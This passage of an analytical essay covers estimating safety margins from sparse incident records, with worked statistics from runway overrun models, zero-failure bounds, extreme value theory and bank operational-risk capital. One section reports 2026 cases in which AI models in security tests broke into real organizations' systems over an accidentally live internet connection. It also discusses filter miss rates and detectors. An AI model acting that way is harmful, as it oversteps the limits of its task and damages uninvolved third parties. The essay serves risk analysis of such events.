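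Even as a description of coverage, the curve depends on how the software groups reports. An early version that merged reports too freely put more than 260,000 of them into a single incident. The final version adds a report to a group only if it matches every report already there, and it tends to split one incident into several groups. On a test set of 351 real incidents, it produced 476 groups. If it split incidents at the same rate throughout, the 54,386 incidents would really be about 40,000. The software also looks for matches among the 150 most similar reports in each of two searches, which may be why the largest group has 151 reports.

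### The denominator for the 2026 security tests

Companies' own records can be much better than press reports, but they still require judgment, as a 2026 case shows. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organizations (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system. A misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

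Anthropic published the number of runs it examined, which is rare for an AI incident. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents spanning six runs, four of which affected the same organization. Counting the six runs gives a rate of about one in 23,500, while counting the three incidents gives about one in 47,000.

The 141,006 runs may not be the right exposure. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar describes them as runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet, but a model can break into a real company only if it actually has a connection. If, hypothetically, 2,000 of the runs were connected, the rate among them would be 6 in 2,000, or about one in 333. The published rate of one in 23,500 combines the probability that someone misconfigures a test with the probability that a connected model then attacks a real target. A company deciding whether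 to give an AI agent internet access needs only the second probability, because its agent will always be connected, so the published rate could greatly understate its risk.

Other differences have the opposite effect. The models in these tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models, and they were told to break into something. An office assistant with its safeguards on should attack real systems less often, though the test data cannot show how much less.

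The number of incidents also depends on which events are counted. Paganini (2026) reported four incidents as of September in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. If the fourth came from outside the original 141,006 runs, dividing four by 141,006 would combine data from two different records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also reported a case in which a model took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats that case separately because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. That separation makes sense for investigating what went wrong with the test setup, but the UK case may be the most relevant of the five for estimating how often a model with internet access misbehaves.

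The four incidents also share a root cause, the partner's misconfiguration, so they are not independent. There might have been none without that mistake, or dozens if the partner had run ten times as many tests before anyone noticed. Statistical methods that treat each run as independent would make the rate look more precise than it is.

Reporting was also slow. The earliest break-in took place in April 2026, according to McKerchar, and Anthropic found it by reading old transcripts after another company's disclosure. A rate calculated in June would have had a numerator of zero. The count could still rise, because METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, is now investigating independently, and Anthropic has agreed to give it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

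### Near misses, logs and reporting duties

Recording near misses is the easiest way to get more data, because they are so common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. It also cites an estimate that there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. In the security tests, the useful near misses would be runs in which a model reached the internet, recognized that the target was real and stopped. The share of internet-connected runs that ended this way would be more informative about the model than the number of break-ins.

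A near miss is useful for setting a margin only if it could have led to the harm in question. For example, thousands of blocked insults provide little information about requests for help with a weapon. Near-miss reporting also tends to be voluntary, so the share of events it captures is unknown. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which protects the identity of people who report, has received more than two million reports since 1975, and airlines have learned a great deal from it. But if reports doubled one year, flying might have become more dangerous, or pilots might have become more willing to report. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined a similar system. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted near-miss system.

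Guardrail logs don't depend on anyone's willingness to report incidents. A filter can record every request it blocks, the score it assigned, and the total number of requests it processed. These records provide a fixed definition of an incident, an exposure count, and a rough measure of distance, since the score shows how far each request was from the blocking threshold. They are far more useful than any public database to a developer deciding how strict a filter should be.

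The log omits harmful requests that the filter failed to recognize, which are the failures the developer most wants to count. Automated detection misses a good deal in practice. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Reading a random sample of allowed requests is unlikely to reveal these misses because they are so rare. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and the filter misses 1% of those, about one allowed request in 10 million is a miss. A reviewer who read 10,000 allowed requests would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one.

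A second detector, such as a slower model that searches the logs afterward, can help estimate how many harmful requests the filter missed. Suppose the filter caught 90 harmful requests and the second detector caught 50, including 45 that the filter also caught. The filter then seems to catch 45 in 50, or 90%, which implies about 100 harmful requests in total and 10 misses. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate holds only if the two detectors fail independently. If both detectors miss harmful requests in a rare language, for example, the filter's true number of misses is higher than 10.

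Developers' usage data would supply the missing exposure for deployed models. Developers know how many queries they serve and could split them by product, type of user or the tools an agent may use. Zheng and colleagues note that companies often treat reliability data as proprietary, so outside researchers rarely see it. Developers also learn little from usage data about what happens once an answer leaves the system. A developer can more easily count the phishing emails its model wrote than the people who lost money to them, and cloud providers or the makers of other apps may hold the signs of harm. Developers may have no usage data for models that people download and run themselves.

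The law can force companies to hand over incident data they would otherwise keep private, as California's rule on self-driving cars does, but the duties for general AI models cover much less. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and counts only harm that has occurred. SB 53, a California law on frontier models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Both laws aim at rare, severe events, so they will yield few cases and almost none of the near misses that show how the distance to harm varies.

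Companies also adapt their reporting to the wording of the law. Some US states once exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then did not report such breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. A duty to report incidents also supplies only the numerator of a rate. California can calculate collisions per mile because it requires reports of both collisions and miles driven. A law for language models would likewise have to require query counts for the same models and dates as the incidents.

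## Fitting a distribution and reading off the margin: the runway case

Runway overruns have the kind of record that most AI incidents lack. Investigators often note how far past the runway an aircraft stopped, and traffic counts show how many others landed safely. Researchers have fitted a curve to the overrun distances, so an airport can calculate how much protection a safety area of any length gives. The FAA chose 1,000 feet as its standard length well before it had such a curve.

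### How the standard reached 1,000 feet

Under an earlier US standard, the runway safety area extended only 200 feet past each end of the runway, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Analysis of Aircraft Overruns and Undershoots for Runway Safety Areas* (2008). The FAA lengthened the area as aircraft became larger and faster. A circular that took effect in February 1983 called for 1,000 feet, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2003). For small private aircraft landing in clear weather, the standard in the FAA's *Runway Safety Areas* (2000) is only 240 feet. In 1990, an FAA study compiled the locations of commercial aircraft accidents near runways, which the agency used to validate the dimensions it had adopted.

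Many airports never met the standard. After a DC-9 ran off a runway in Denver in 1976, the NTSB asked the FAA to require the longer safety areas at all certificated airports, and the FAA replied that this would be impractical. A rule in force from 1988 required airports to meet the current standard only when they built, rebuilt or significantly expanded a runway, and then only where practicable. By November 2000, 55% of safety areas met the standard, 31% could have met it with feasible work, and 14% could not. In March 2000, a Boeing 737 touched down at Burbank, California, at about 182 knots and overran a runway with no significant safety area at that end. It hit a blast fence and the airport's perimeter wall, and came to rest on a city street near a gas station.

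An airport with room for only 300 or 600 feet of safety area cannot use a fixed standard to work out how much protection that would give. The Airport Cooperative Research Program (ACRP) offered a risk model instead in two reports, the 2008 analysis (ACRP 3) and the Transportation Research Board's *Improved Models for Risk Assessment of Runway Safety Areas* (ACRP 50), published in 2011. The second report came with software that airports can run on their own traffic. The FAA still sets standard dimensions, so the model mainly helps airports that cannot meet them compare alternatives.

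### The record behind the curve

According to its National Academies Press edition, ACRP 50 screened more than 260,000 accident and incident reports from 11 countries, chosen because their accident rates were similar to the American one. It excluded helicopters, piston-engine and single-engine aircraft, very light aircraft, and military, crop-dusting and flight-school operations. It kept only events within 2,000 feet of the runway's end and 1,000 feet of its centerline. This left 1,414 events, including 501 landing overruns and 123 take-off overruns. The rest were undershoots, in which an aircraft touches down short of the runway, and veer-offs, in which it runs off the side.

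The researchers used only US records to estimate how often overruns happen, because only the United States had comprehensive records of minor incidents. They fitted the distribution of distances to events from all the countries. In ACRP 3, about a quarter of the landing overruns came from Canadian, British, French and other sources that supplied only accidents. Aircraft in those accidents probably rolled farther than aircraft in the average American overrun, so multiplying the two estimates may overstate the failure rate slightly.

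Some short overruns are also missing from the data, since a crew that rolls 50 feet onto grass without damage may not report it. The Transportation Research Board researchers expected far more incidents than accidents in the US data but found nearly equal numbers. They estimated that about 17 incidents were missing, compared with 240 known landing overruns, and gave the known incidents more weight to compensate. Adding 17 short overruns raises the incident rate by 7% but doesn't change the failure rate at 1,000 feet.

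### Whether an aircraft overruns

The model's first part estimates the probability of an overrun from the conditions of each flight. It uses logistic regression, which adds up a score and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(overrun) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b))

The score b is a constant plus a coefficient for each condition that applies. In an example from the Transportation Research Board, a Boeing 737-800 lands in poor weather at a hypothetical airport:

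| Item | Contribution to b |
|---|---|
| Constant | −15.456 |
| Cloud ceiling below 1,000 feet | +1.832 |
| Visibility below 2 miles | +2.428 |
| Crosswind above 12 knots | +1.518 |
| Temperature above 25°C | +0.265 |
| Total | −9.413 |

The probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^9.413), or about one overrun in 12,200 such landings. With none of the four conditions present, the same formula gives about one in 5.2 million.

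The researchers had records of most overruns but sampled only 242,420 normal flights, about one in every 2,600 that took place. Overruns were therefore far more common in their data than in reality, so the fitted constant of −7.656 was too high. They corrected it by subtracting about 7.80, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the fraction of overruns sampled to the fraction of normal flights sampled. Without this correction, the model would have overstated the probability of an overrun by a factor of roughly 2,400. A developer that fitted such a model to every known jailbreak and a small sample of ordinary queries would need the same correction.

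ACRP 50 added headwind, tailwind and the ratio of the runway length an aircraft needs to the length available to the model. The National Academies report a C-value of 0.87 for the new model on landing overruns. This means that, given one overrun and one normal landing picked at random, the model would assign the overrun the higher probability 87% of the time. The C-value measures only how well the model ranks flights, so a model could rank them perfectly and still give every flight a probability ten times too high.

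### How far it goes

The second part is the location model, which supplies the exceedance probability. For a distance x past the end of the runway, in feet:

P(beyond x) = e^(−a·xⁿ)

The coefficient a determines how quickly the share of aircraft still rolling drops with distance, and the exponent n determines whether that rate changes along the way. If n is 1, an aircraft that has already rolled 800 feet is as likely to stop within the next 100 feet as one that has just left the runway. If n is above 1, an aircraft becomes more likely to stop the farther it rolls, and the tail is short. If n is below 1, it becomes less likely to stop, and the tail is long.

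To fit the curve, an analyst sorts the overruns by distance and calculates the share that went past each one. The analyst then looks for the a and n that bring the curve closest to those shares. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line, which makes the fit easier:

ln(−ln P) = ln a + n·ln x

Two points are enough to draw such a line. In the ACRP 50 data, about 23% of landing overruns went past 500 feet and about 5% went past 1,000. For these shares, ln(−ln P) is 0.385 and 1.097. Dividing their difference, 0.712, by the difference in ln x, 0.693, gives n ≈ 1.03, and a is then about 0.0025. The researchers fitted the line to every usable distance and got the coefficients below. The last column gives the formula's value at 1,000 feet.

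| Event | Points in the fit | a | n | Share past 1,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing overrun | 305 | 0.00321 | 0.984941 | 5.5% |
| Take-off overrun | 89 | 0.00109 | 1.06764 | 17.6% |

For landing overruns, 1,000 raised to the power 0.984941 is about 901. Multiplying by 0.00321 gives 2.89, and e^(−2.89) is 0.055. For take-off overruns the same steps give e^(−1.74), or 0.176.

Because n is so close to 1, about a quarter of the landing aircraft still rolling stop in each further 100 feet. Take-off overruns go farther, with only about 14% stopping in the first 100 feet, probably because many of the aircraft are moving fast when they leave the runway. In the ACRP 3 data, pilots had abandoned the take-off at high speed in 67% of take-off overruns.

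### What it hits

The third part estimates consequences. The Transportation Research Board researchers first tried to predict the cost of an accident from distance alone, but the relationship was poor, so they used the location curve to estimate impact speed instead. The farther an aircraft would have rolled past an obstacle, the faster it must be moving when it hits the obstacle.

Suppose a building stands 600 feet past the runway, and an aircraft hits it too slowly to do serious harm if it would otherwise have stopped within the next 200 feet. By the ACRP 50 curve, 17% of landing overruns go at least 600 feet and 10% would go past 800. In the model, 10% of overruns are therefore severe, before allowing for aircraft that pass to one side of the building.

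The calculation for water needs no such allowance for speed. In the bad-weather example, the 737's runway has a safety area of only 100 feet, with water around it. Using a location curve adjusted for terrain, the researchers calculated that 81% of overruns would pass 100 feet. The few that would leave the strip sideways raise the share to 82%, so about one such landing in 15,000 would end in the water.

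The model has the least data on the speed at which each kind of obstacle causes serious damage. The researchers set these speeds by engineering judgment rather than from crashworthiness data, according to the National Academies Press summary of ACRP 50. An airport with a mix of fences, antennas and ditches can't ignore this weakness, though it matters little where the safety area ends at a cliff.

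### Solving for the margin

To find a margin, the analyst runs the location formula backward. Let p be the target failure rate divided by the incident rate. The margin m is then:

m = (ln(1/p) ÷ a)^(1/n)

Suppose, for illustration, that 4 landings in every 10 million overrun the runway and the target is one failure in 100 million landings, or 0.1 per 10 million. The exceedance probability can then be at most 0.1 ÷ 4, or 2.5%. The natural logarithm of 1 ÷ 0.025 is 3.69, and dividing by 0.00321 gives about 1,149. Raising this to the power 1 ÷ 0.984941 gives a required length of 1,280 feet. The standard area is 280 feet shorter than that, and an airport without the land to extend it might consider an arresting bed.

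Actual US overrun rates are higher for landings than for take-offs. The National Academies Press edition gives historical figures of 9.5 overruns per 10 million landings and 2.4 per 10 million take-offs. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives about 0.53 landings and 0.42 take-offs per 10 million that would pass 1,000 feet. Take-off overruns are a quarter as common, but they contribute nearly as many failures because they go farther. To meet the target of one in 100 million, the area would have to be about 1,585 feet long for landings and 1,760 feet for take-offs. An airport that sized the area from landing overruns alone, because they are more common, would make it too short to meet the target for take-offs.

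### Checking the fit

The curves match the recorded shares closely:

| | Landing, recorded | Landing, curve | Take-off, recorded | Take-off, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past 500 feet | 23% | 23.2% | 44% | 43.6% |
| Past 1,000 feet | 5% | 5.5% | 17% | 17.6% |

The paper also reports an R² of 99.8% for landing overruns and 99.2% for take-off overruns. R² measures how much of the variation in the data the curve accounts for. High values are expected here, because cumulative shares can only fall as distance grows, and any reasonable falling curve will fit them well. R² also depends mainly on the many short overruns. At 2,000 feet, the landing curve gives an exceedance probability of 0.33%. If the true figure were 1%, the curve would be off by less than one percentage point, which would hardly affect R², but the failure rate at that distance would be three times the estimate.

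Few overruns are long enough to bear directly on the margin. The curve implies that about 17 of the 305 landing overruns went past 1,000 feet and only about 8 went past 1,280. An analyst should compare the predicted and recorded counts at those distances, or plot the data on the double-logarithm scale, where a misfit in the tail shows up as a bend in the line.

ACRP 3 fits one curve to the raw overrun distances and another to distances adjusted to a standard airport with level ground and a long, hard runway. An aircraft that stopped after 500 feet in mud would have rolled much farther on pavement, so the adjustment lengthens many overruns. Both curves fit closely, with an R² of 99.8% for the raw curve and 99.5% for the adjusted one, but they give very different results. On the raw curve, 5.8% of landing overruns pass 1,000 feet, compared with 24.8% on the adjusted curve. For an exceedance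 probability of 2.5%, the raw curve gives a margin of about 1,315 feet and the adjusted curve about 3,250 feet. The raw figure suits an airport whose safety area resembles those in the record, while an airport with a paved safety area may need far more length.

The researchers excluded overruns longer than 2,000 feet because no airport could feasibly build a safety area that long and the extra benefit would be small. This limit makes sense for comparing shorter areas, but it directly affects the tail of the distribution by removing the worst failures from the record. Aviation Week's *The Role Of Runway Safety Areas, Part 1* describes a jet that stopped about 2,010 feet past the runway, after crossing a four-lane highway and hitting three vehicles.

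Suppose 2% of all landing overruns stop beyond 2,000 feet and are missing from the data. The true share past 1,000 feet is 2% + 98% × 5.5%, or 7.4%. To keep the true share past the margin at 2.5%, only about 0.5% of the recorded overruns may pass it, so the margin must increase from 1,280 to about 1,840 feet. If 2.5% or more of all overruns stopped beyond 2,000 feet, no safety area shorter than 2,000 feet could meet the target.

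Obstacles shorten some of the recorded distances too. The 737 at Burbank was still moving at about 32 knots when it hit the fence, so it would have rolled farther over open ground. Statisticians call such a distance censored, because it is only a minimum. An analyst can still fit the curve by treating censored distances as minimums, provided the reports identify which aircraft hit something.

### One curve for many airports

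A single location curve also averages over differences between airports. In ACRP 50, weather and runway length change the probability of an overrun but not the distance curve. Ice probably affects both, so an airport where most overruns happen on ice may have a longer tail than the model predicts. If half of all overruns happened at airports where 2% pass 1,000 feet, and half at airports where 9% do, the pooled share would be 5.5%. That is nearly three times the true share for the first group and less than two-thirds of the true share for the second.

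The first part of the model captures some local differences. In ACRP 50's tests on eight US airports, the average estimated risk ranged from 1.4 accidents per 10 million operations in Miami to 55 per 10 million at Yeager Airport in West Virginia, which had short safety areas at the time. Conditions can vary as much within one airport. ACRP 3 used real traffic data to study one end of a hypothetical runway. In one direction, 34% of landings carried a risk of a severe accident above one in a million, compared with 2% in the other. Pilots rarely landed in the riskier direction, and visibility was below two miles for over 30% of those landings.

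The same eight airports provided a check on the predicted rates. The National Academies Press edition describes the agreement as excellent, and for all accidents together it was: the model estimated 3.9 per 10 million operations and the record showed 4.0. The separate types agreed less well:

| Accidents per 10 million landings or take-offs | Estimated | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Landing overruns | 3.7 | 1.6 |
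| Take-off overruns | 0.86 | 2.6 |

The model overestimated the rate of landing overruns by a factor of 2.3 and underestimated the rate of take-off overruns by a factor of 3, so the errors partly canceled in the total. The recorded rates come from only three landing accidents and five take-off accidents, so chance could explain much of the gap between the model and the record. But an airport that sizes its safety area for take-offs would be relying on the estimate that was too low.

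This test compared accident rates and did not check how far the aircraft rolled. A later study of veer-offs did check this, and its location curves agreed well with an independent sample of 91 events, according to the National Academies Press. But a sample of that size would be expected to contain only two or three events beyond the distance that 2.5% of veer-offs exceed.

The researchers could not include some causes in the model, such as approach speed and touchdown point, and they found some human error in most of the events, as the National Academies Press edition notes. They therefore limit the model to planning and warn against using it to judge a flight in progress. Pilots may also respond to the margin itself. In several ACRP 3 cases, pilots braked less hard than they could have because they were heading for a particular taxiway exit. The researchers suggest that spare runway may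 encourage pilots to use more of it.

### Putting an interval around the margin

The margin of 1,280 feet comes from one sample, and another 305 overruns would have given a different answer. An analyst can estimate how different by resampling, a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw 305 distances at random from the record, allowing the same one to come up more than once.
2. Fit a and n to the new sample and solve for the margin.
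3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the margins.

The location formula is a Weibull distribution, so a standard approximation can give an interval around the 1,280-foot estimate without the original distances. For 305 independent overruns, the interval is about 1,115 to 1,470 feet. An airport that wants to be confident of meeting its target should build to the upper end, because the true requirement is about as likely to be above 1,280 feet as below it.

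A cruder method does not rely on the curve's shape. Among 305 overruns, the number that pass the true 2.5% distance will be between 3 and 13 about 96% of the time. We can therefore be about 96% confident that this distance lies between the 14th-longest and the 3rd-longest overrun in the record. If the record followed the fitted curve exactly, those two overruns would be about 1,070 and 1,610 feet. The interval is wider because it uses only the order of the distances.

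The interval widens quickly with fewer incidents. For take-off overruns, an exceedance probability of 2.5% requires about 2,020 feet, and the Weibull approximation based on 89 points gives an interval of roughly 1,600 to 2,560 feet. The 2,020-foot estimate is an extrapolation, because the data end at 2,000 feet.

The incident rate is also uncertain. If the invented rate of 4 per 10 million came from 40 overruns in 100 million landings, its 95% interval would be about 2.9 to 5.5 per 10 million. Varying the rate alone across that interval would give margins from about 1,160 to 1,390 feet. To combine the two sources of uncertainty, the analyst draws a new incident rate for each bootstrap sample of distances.

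None of these intervals accounts for choices the analyst made before fitting the curve. Restoring a missing 2% of long overruns moved the margin to 1,840 feet, and the ACRP 3 adjustment for terrain moved it to 3,250, both well outside the interval of 1,115 to 1,470 feet. Collecting more overruns under the same rules would narrow the interval without correcting those rules, so the analyst should repeat the calculation under each defensible choice and give the decision-maker all the resulting margins.

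## Setting a margin when incidents are few or absent

The runway calculation drew on 305 landing overruns, but a developer about to release a model may have recorded no instances of the failure it most wants to prevent. A clean record still puts an upper bound on the failure rate, though the bound is usually too loose for a strict target. To justify a tighter bound, the developer has to assume something about the failure rate itself or the shape of the tail.

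### What a clean record proves

Suppose each of n trials fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, an analyst can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

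Showing that a system meets a target failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. One million is too few, because a system that fails at twice the target rate would still have a 14% chance of completing them without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials.

Testing whether a guardrail meets the first miss rate calculated earlier, one in 3,650, takes about 11,000 harmful requests, and the guardrail must block all of them. The second rate, one in 3.65 million, takes about 11 million requests, again with no misses. People could write 11,000 requests by hand, but they would need software to produce 11 million, and those would probably resemble one another more than real attacks do.

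Gathering the evidence from real use is also slow. A developer that accepts one severe failure a year needs three years without one to show that it meets the limit. More traffic doesn't shorten the wait, because the failure rate allowed per query falls in the same proportion.

The rule also assumes that trials are independent and that someone would notice every failure. If 3 million test queries are rewordings of 300 prompts, and all versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the developer has only 300 independent trials and a bound of 1%. If reviewers spot only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n.

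### Adding prior knowledge

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian statistics, they express that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. Analysts often use a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), as the prior. It works roughly as if they had already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* trials without a failure, it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

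Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the prior matters when the record is clean. In their example, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167. The 95% upper bound on its risk depends on the prior:

| Prior | 95% upper bound |
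|---|---|
| None (rule of three) | 1.8% |
| Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely | 1.8% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common "neutral" choice | 1.1% |
| Beta(0.042, 27.96), based on the old agent | 0.11% |

Statisticians regard both Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5) as assuming very little, but the bounds they produce differ by more than a third. Other supposedly neutral priors can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. These differences would hardly matter if the data contained many failures. Winkler and colleagues also point out that neutral priors are unrealistic here, since they imply a 50% chance that the new agent harms more than half of all patients. They recommend using a prior that represents what people actually know.

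Their own prior sets the average risk at the old agent's 0.15% and gives a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits these modest-sounding choices also gives about a 66% chance that the risk is below one in a million, before any patient has received the drug. Anyone using this prior to test a target of one in a million would start out believing that the system probably meets it. An analyst should therefore check the probability a prior gives to meeting the target, as well as its average.

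For a new AI model, the obvious source of a prior is the previous model's record. Suppose the previous model handled 2 million queries of some kind without a failure. If the developer starts from Beta(1, 1) and adds those queries to the new model's record at full weight, the new model needs only 1 million more queries without a failure to reach one in a million. At half weight, it needs 2 million. The right weight depends on how similar the two models are, which the developer can't determine from the failure-free records.

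A cautious bound can also mislead a decision. The daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first newborn to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate gave about a 2% chance that she had the disorder. Using the average rate from a prior based on expert advice gave about 5%. The upper bound was therefore the less cautious choice, because it made the alarm look less credible. A developer would make the same mistake by using an upper bound on the false-alarm rate to judge the first alert from a system that watches for an AI agent stealing data.

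*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining upper bounds also makes the result too pessimistic. Suppose two independent filters have each blocked 1,000 harmful requests without a miss. Multiplying their 95% upper bounds of 3 in 1,000 gives a bound of 9 in a million on the rate at which both miss. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior for each filter, the correct 95% bound is about 4 in a million. However, wrongly assuming that the filters are independent could cause a much larger error.

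### Fitting only the tail

A record with no failures may still contain near misses, and their distances can help estimate how far a rare incident might go. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that uses the largest values in a sample to extrapolate beyond them. Researchers have also applied it to rare outputs of language models.

The usual method ignores small incidents and models only those that pass some high threshold u. As Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae note in *Robust estimation of operational risk*, a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan supports using one family of curves for the excess over the threshold, whatever the full distribution looks like. This family is the generalized Pareto distribution. For an incident that has passed u, the chance that it goes at least a further distance y is:

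P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how quickly the tail falls at first. The shape ξ (the Greek letter xi) determines what happens farther out:

- If ξ is negative, the tail is bounded, and no incident goes beyond u + σ ÷ |ξ|.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls like a power law. At 1 or above, the average excess is infinite, so an analyst can't calculate the expected harm that a margin would avert.

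To find the margin, let q be the share of incidents that pass the threshold and p the exceedance probability that the target requires. Then:

m = u + (σ ÷ ξ) × ((q ÷ p)^ξ − 1)

For an exponential tail this becomes m = u + σ × ln(q ÷ p).

The theorem holds only as the threshold rises toward the extreme end of the distribution. A low threshold lets ordinary incidents shape the curve, which may bias the tail, while a high one leaves too few incidents to estimate σ and ξ. Analysts usually fit the curve at several thresholds and look for a range of thresholds over which the estimate of ξ stays steady, because a true generalized Pareto tail has the same ξ above any higher threshold.

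That check does not always protect the analyst. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger studied the g-and-h distribution, a flexible curve that other researchers had proposed for bank losses, and showed that its tail approaches the generalized Pareto form extremely slowly. Estimates of rare values may therefore be inaccurate even though the theorem applies.

### One record, three margins

A made-up runway example shows how much ξ matters. Suppose an airport authority has recorded 100 overruns, of which 20 went past 500 feet and 5 past 1,000 feet. With the threshold at 500 feet, each of the three tails below matches both counts exactly.

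| | Bounded (ξ = −0.5, σ = 500) | Exponential (ξ = 0, σ = 361) | Heavy (ξ = 0.5, σ = 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected overruns past 750 feet | 11.3 | 10 | 8.9 |
| Expected overruns past 1,250 feet | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Margin that 1 in 40 overruns would pass | 1,146 feet | 1,250 feet | 1,414 feet |
| Margin that 1 in 1,000 would pass | 1,429 feet | 2,411 feet | 7,071 feet |
| Margin that 1 in a million would pass | 1,498 feet | 4,902 feet | 223,607 feet |

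Counting overruns past 750 or 1,250 feet would not distinguish the three tails, because the expected counts differ by only about two. At 1 in 40, close to the range of the data, the choice of tail changes the margin by less than 300 feet. At 1 in 1,000, the heavy tail requires five times the length that the bounded tail does, and at 1 in a million it requires a safety area 42 miles long.

Fitting ξ to all 20 long overruns instead of matching two counts helps only a little. If the estimate of ξ is zero, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.44 to 0.44. That range includes tails nearly as different as those in the table. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would require about 380 overruns past the threshold, or about 1,900 overruns in all.

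An aircraft leaves the runway with limited energy and loses it to friction, so planners can rule out an overrun of 42 miles even without enough incident data to do so. Financial losses have no comparable limit, and neither do many of the harms that AI might cause. A filter's suspicion score has a maximum, but only because its designers chose the scale.

### Banks and the thousand-year loss

Banks tried this kind of extrapolation on a large scale. Regulators use the term "operational risk" for the risk that a bank loses money through fraud, lawsuits, computer failures or staff mistakes, rather than through bad loans or market movements. The category gained attention after a rogue trader bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995. Under Basel II, the international banking rules of 2004, a bank could calculate its own capital requirement for these losses with its supervisor's approval. This capital is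 a safety margin because it absorbs losses that would otherwise make the bank fail.

Under the rules in the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, a bank's capital for operational losses had to meet a standard comparable to the 99.9th percentile of those losses over one year, a level they would exceed about once in 1,000 years. A bank needed at least five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the method. It also had to use data from other banks, experts' scenarios, and information about its business and internal controls.

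In the most common version of the method, a bank fitted one distribution to the number of losses per year and another to the size of each loss. It then simulated many years and found the annual total that only one year in 1,000 exceeded. *Practice Oriented and Monte Carlo Based Estimation of the Value-at-Risk* (Greselin, Piacenza and Zitikis, 2019) gives an approximation that works like the runway calculation. It divides 0.001 by the number of losses per year to get the exceedance probability for a single loss. A bank with 100 losses a year therefore has to find the loss size that only one loss in 100,000 would exceed. Doing so without extrapolating would take about 100,000 losses, or 1,000 years of data, and banks had 10 to 15 years at most.

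The rules allowed experts' scenarios to carry more weight for business lines with heavy tails and few losses, because estimates based mainly on loss data could be unreliable there. In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the available data, and found many of the problems "insurmountable". Mignola, who then chaired a consortium through which banks pool loss data, told a conference that one or a few very large losses tend to dominate the record, according to Central Banking's *Basel's '99.9% standard' for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief*.

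Heavy tails also bias the estimated margin upward, as Opdyke (2014) explains in *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness*. Overestimating ξ raises the margin far more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Suppose the true ξ is 0, and an analyst is equally likely to estimate −0.5 or 0.5. The estimate of ξ is right on average, but the two 1-in-1,000 margins in the runway table average 4,250 feet, when the correct margin is 2,411 feet.

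The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed withdrawing the method because the models were complex and banks' practices varied too widely for the results to be compared, which had eroded confidence in banks' reported capital ratios. The committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) adds that the capital requirements for operational risk had not covered some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that sources of loss such as misconduct fines were hard to predict with models. It also warns that banks have an incentive to understate their risks when their own internal models, of any kind, set the minimum capital.

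The shortage of tail data probably contributed to the variation the committee complained about, though the committee did not give it as its main reason. Two banks with the same losses could fit different but defensible tails and arrive at very different capital figures. A bank that preferred the lower figure could easily have found a respectable argument for it. Capital-style buffers for AI developers would create the same temptation if each developer chose its own tail.

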